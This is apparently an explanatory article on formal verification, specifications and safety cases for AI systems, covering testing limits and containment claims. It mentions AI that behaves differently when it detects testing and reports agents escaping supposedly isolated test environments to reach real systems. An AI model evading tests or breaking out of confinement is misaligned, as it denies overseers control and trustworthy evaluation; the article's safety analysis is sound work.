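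For machines, Omohundro proposed formal models of every relevant level, with certificates that a machine can check. A proof about one car's brakes, for example, would not prevent someone from taking control of many self-driving cars to block roads and demand money. Engineers already have good methods for chips, operating systems and other software, but not for the AI in the car or for the society around it. Even chip designers usually verify only the smaller parts of a processor and test the complete design with random simulations.

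### Who writes the specification now?

AI has made proofs easier to produce, so more of the risk now lies in the specification. Ammann wrote that as verification expands, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and that people need to examine these carefully.

Dalrymple and colleagues discussed a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. Fisher, Dennis and Webster had verified that kind of property in 2013, but their agents stored beliefs as readable statements, and nobody has a reliable way to read the beliefs of a large network. An easily measured substitute for harm could fail in the same way as the chess robot's ten-foot rule about cash machines.

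The researchers hoped that AI could help here too, by suggesting specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two of them disagree. This improves on Omohundro's early plan, which did not explain how people would judge S1's description of human values. A well-chosen disagreement can reveal a mistake that someone reading the formulas would miss. But people still have to decide which answer is right, and comparing two specifications will not reveal an omission they share.

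Other questions are political. Under the 2024 framework, society would ideally decide together how much risk to accept, and ARIA has funded six teams to study how specifications can reflect social values. A proof makes it easier for the public to see what a developer has promised, but people still have to decide whose preferences the specification should reflect.

Tegmark and Omohundro replied that people don't need to define harm first, because simpler specifications would already be very useful. For example, most people can agree that nobody should get into a computer without valid credentials. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* also welcomed verified software, but denied that it could replace other work on AI safety. He thought a plan to build only such software instead of general AI would lose to the competition. ARIA's judgement that agreement on gatekeepers had become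 less likely supports this prediction. Dalrymple and colleagues expected the cost of verification to fall once people could reuse the specifications and tools. That would reduce the pressure to skip verification, but might not remove it.

### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous technology.

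A safety case can include a proof, but can also rely on tests, expert judgement and plans for dealing with failures. For example, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), an article on safety cases for advanced AI, cites a template for arguing that a model isn't capable of causing serious harm through cyberattacks. This argument doesn't require defining harm in a formal language. But it fails once the model becomes capable enough, and a proof checker can't confirm each step as it can with a proof.

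Tests also support weaker conclusions than people may think. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that a self-driving car that completes a million miles without a failure probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. However, a car that fails once every million miles on average still has a 37 per cent chance of completing that distance without a failure. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes three million miles. Even then, the result applies only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers may start to behave more aggressively around such cars. Tests are even less reliable for an AI that can tell when people are testing it.

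The two approaches work best together. A safety case for an AI agent might include the claims that the agent cannot reach the internet, that its operators can stop it, and that it gives honest advice. Proofs about the operating system could partly support the first two claims, but the third would need other evidence.

Claims that an AI agent is isolated need strong support. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had reached real systems from test environments meant to be isolated, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was tightening its restrictions in response to one such case. Verified software could remove some of the errors that let a program escape confinement. Operators would still have to decide which connections the agent may use, and a verified kernel would enforce those decisions even if they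 were mistaken.
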